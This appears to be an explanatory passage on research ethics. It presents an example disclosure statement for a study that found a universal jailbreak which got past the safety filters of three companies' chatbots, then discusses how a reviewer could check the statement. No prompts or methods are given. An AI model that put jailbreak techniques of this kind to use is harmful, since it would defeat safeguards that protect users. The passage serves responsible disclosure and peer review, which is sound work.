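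Researchers found a universal jailbreak for Company A's chatbot. From 1 to 5 March they tried it once on each of 400 harmful requests, and 200 produced an answer that met the paper's definition of harm. Brief trials succeeded on chatbots from Companies B and C. The study could affect the three companies and their users, anyone targeted by a person who misuses the method, the five students who ran the tests, and the hobbyists whose forum posts suggested it. The paper quotes no posts and names no hobbyists. The students knew beforehand what they might read and could stop without losing pay, and one stopped after two days. None of their supervisors marks their coursework. The university's ethics board approved the students' part in the study and did not assess the rest. On 6 March the researchers sent each company a report and announced that they would publish no earlier than 5 May. They gave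 Company A 160 of the 200 working prompts, chosen at random. Company A changed its filter on 10 April, and on 20 April none of those 160 prompts worked, but 3 of the other 40 did. Company B says it has repaired the flaw, which the researchers have not verified. Company C has not replied to two messages, so they informed CERT/CC on 6 April. The paper gives the class of weakness, the model versions and the success rates, and the public files contain harmless control requests and the scores. The researchers are withholding the prompts, the harmful answers and the program that sent the requests. Affected developers and independent auditors may apply to see the prompts, and the harmful answers will be deleted on 1 December. Company C's chatbot is probably still vulnerable, and the description may help a skilled reader find a similar method. The method could become more dangerous if it works on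 a stronger model, so the researchers will test Company A's next model before considering further release. The tests broke Company A's terms of service, which the researchers accepted because they knew of no permitted way to measure the failure rate. They ran the tests because schools rely on Company A's safeguards and no independent figures existed. They are publishing because other developers use filters of the same design and they cannot identify them all. If only Company A had been affected, they would have reported the flaw privately and published a short notice without the technical explanation.

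A reviewer could check much of this. The chairs could obtain the companies' acknowledgements and remove the authors' names before passing them to the reviewer. The reviewer could compare the dates, ask for the log of the retest on 20 April, and confirm that the public files contain only what the statement lists. The reviewer could also check that the methods section doesn't reveal what the authors say they are withholding.

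The reviewer would have to take some claims on trust, such as that the authors will delete the harmful answers and that every student felt free to leave. One student did leave, which is mildly reassuring on the second point.

A reviewer can also disagree with what the statement reports. The authors tested for five days before telling anyone, and a reviewer might think they should have sent a first report on 1 March. Reviewers could also disagree about whether the flaw counts as repaired when three of 40 prompts still work. The hardest question is whether to name the class of weakness while Company C's chatbot remains exposed. A reviewer who thinks the authors should wait can ask them what another month would achieve, given that the company has ignored two messages.
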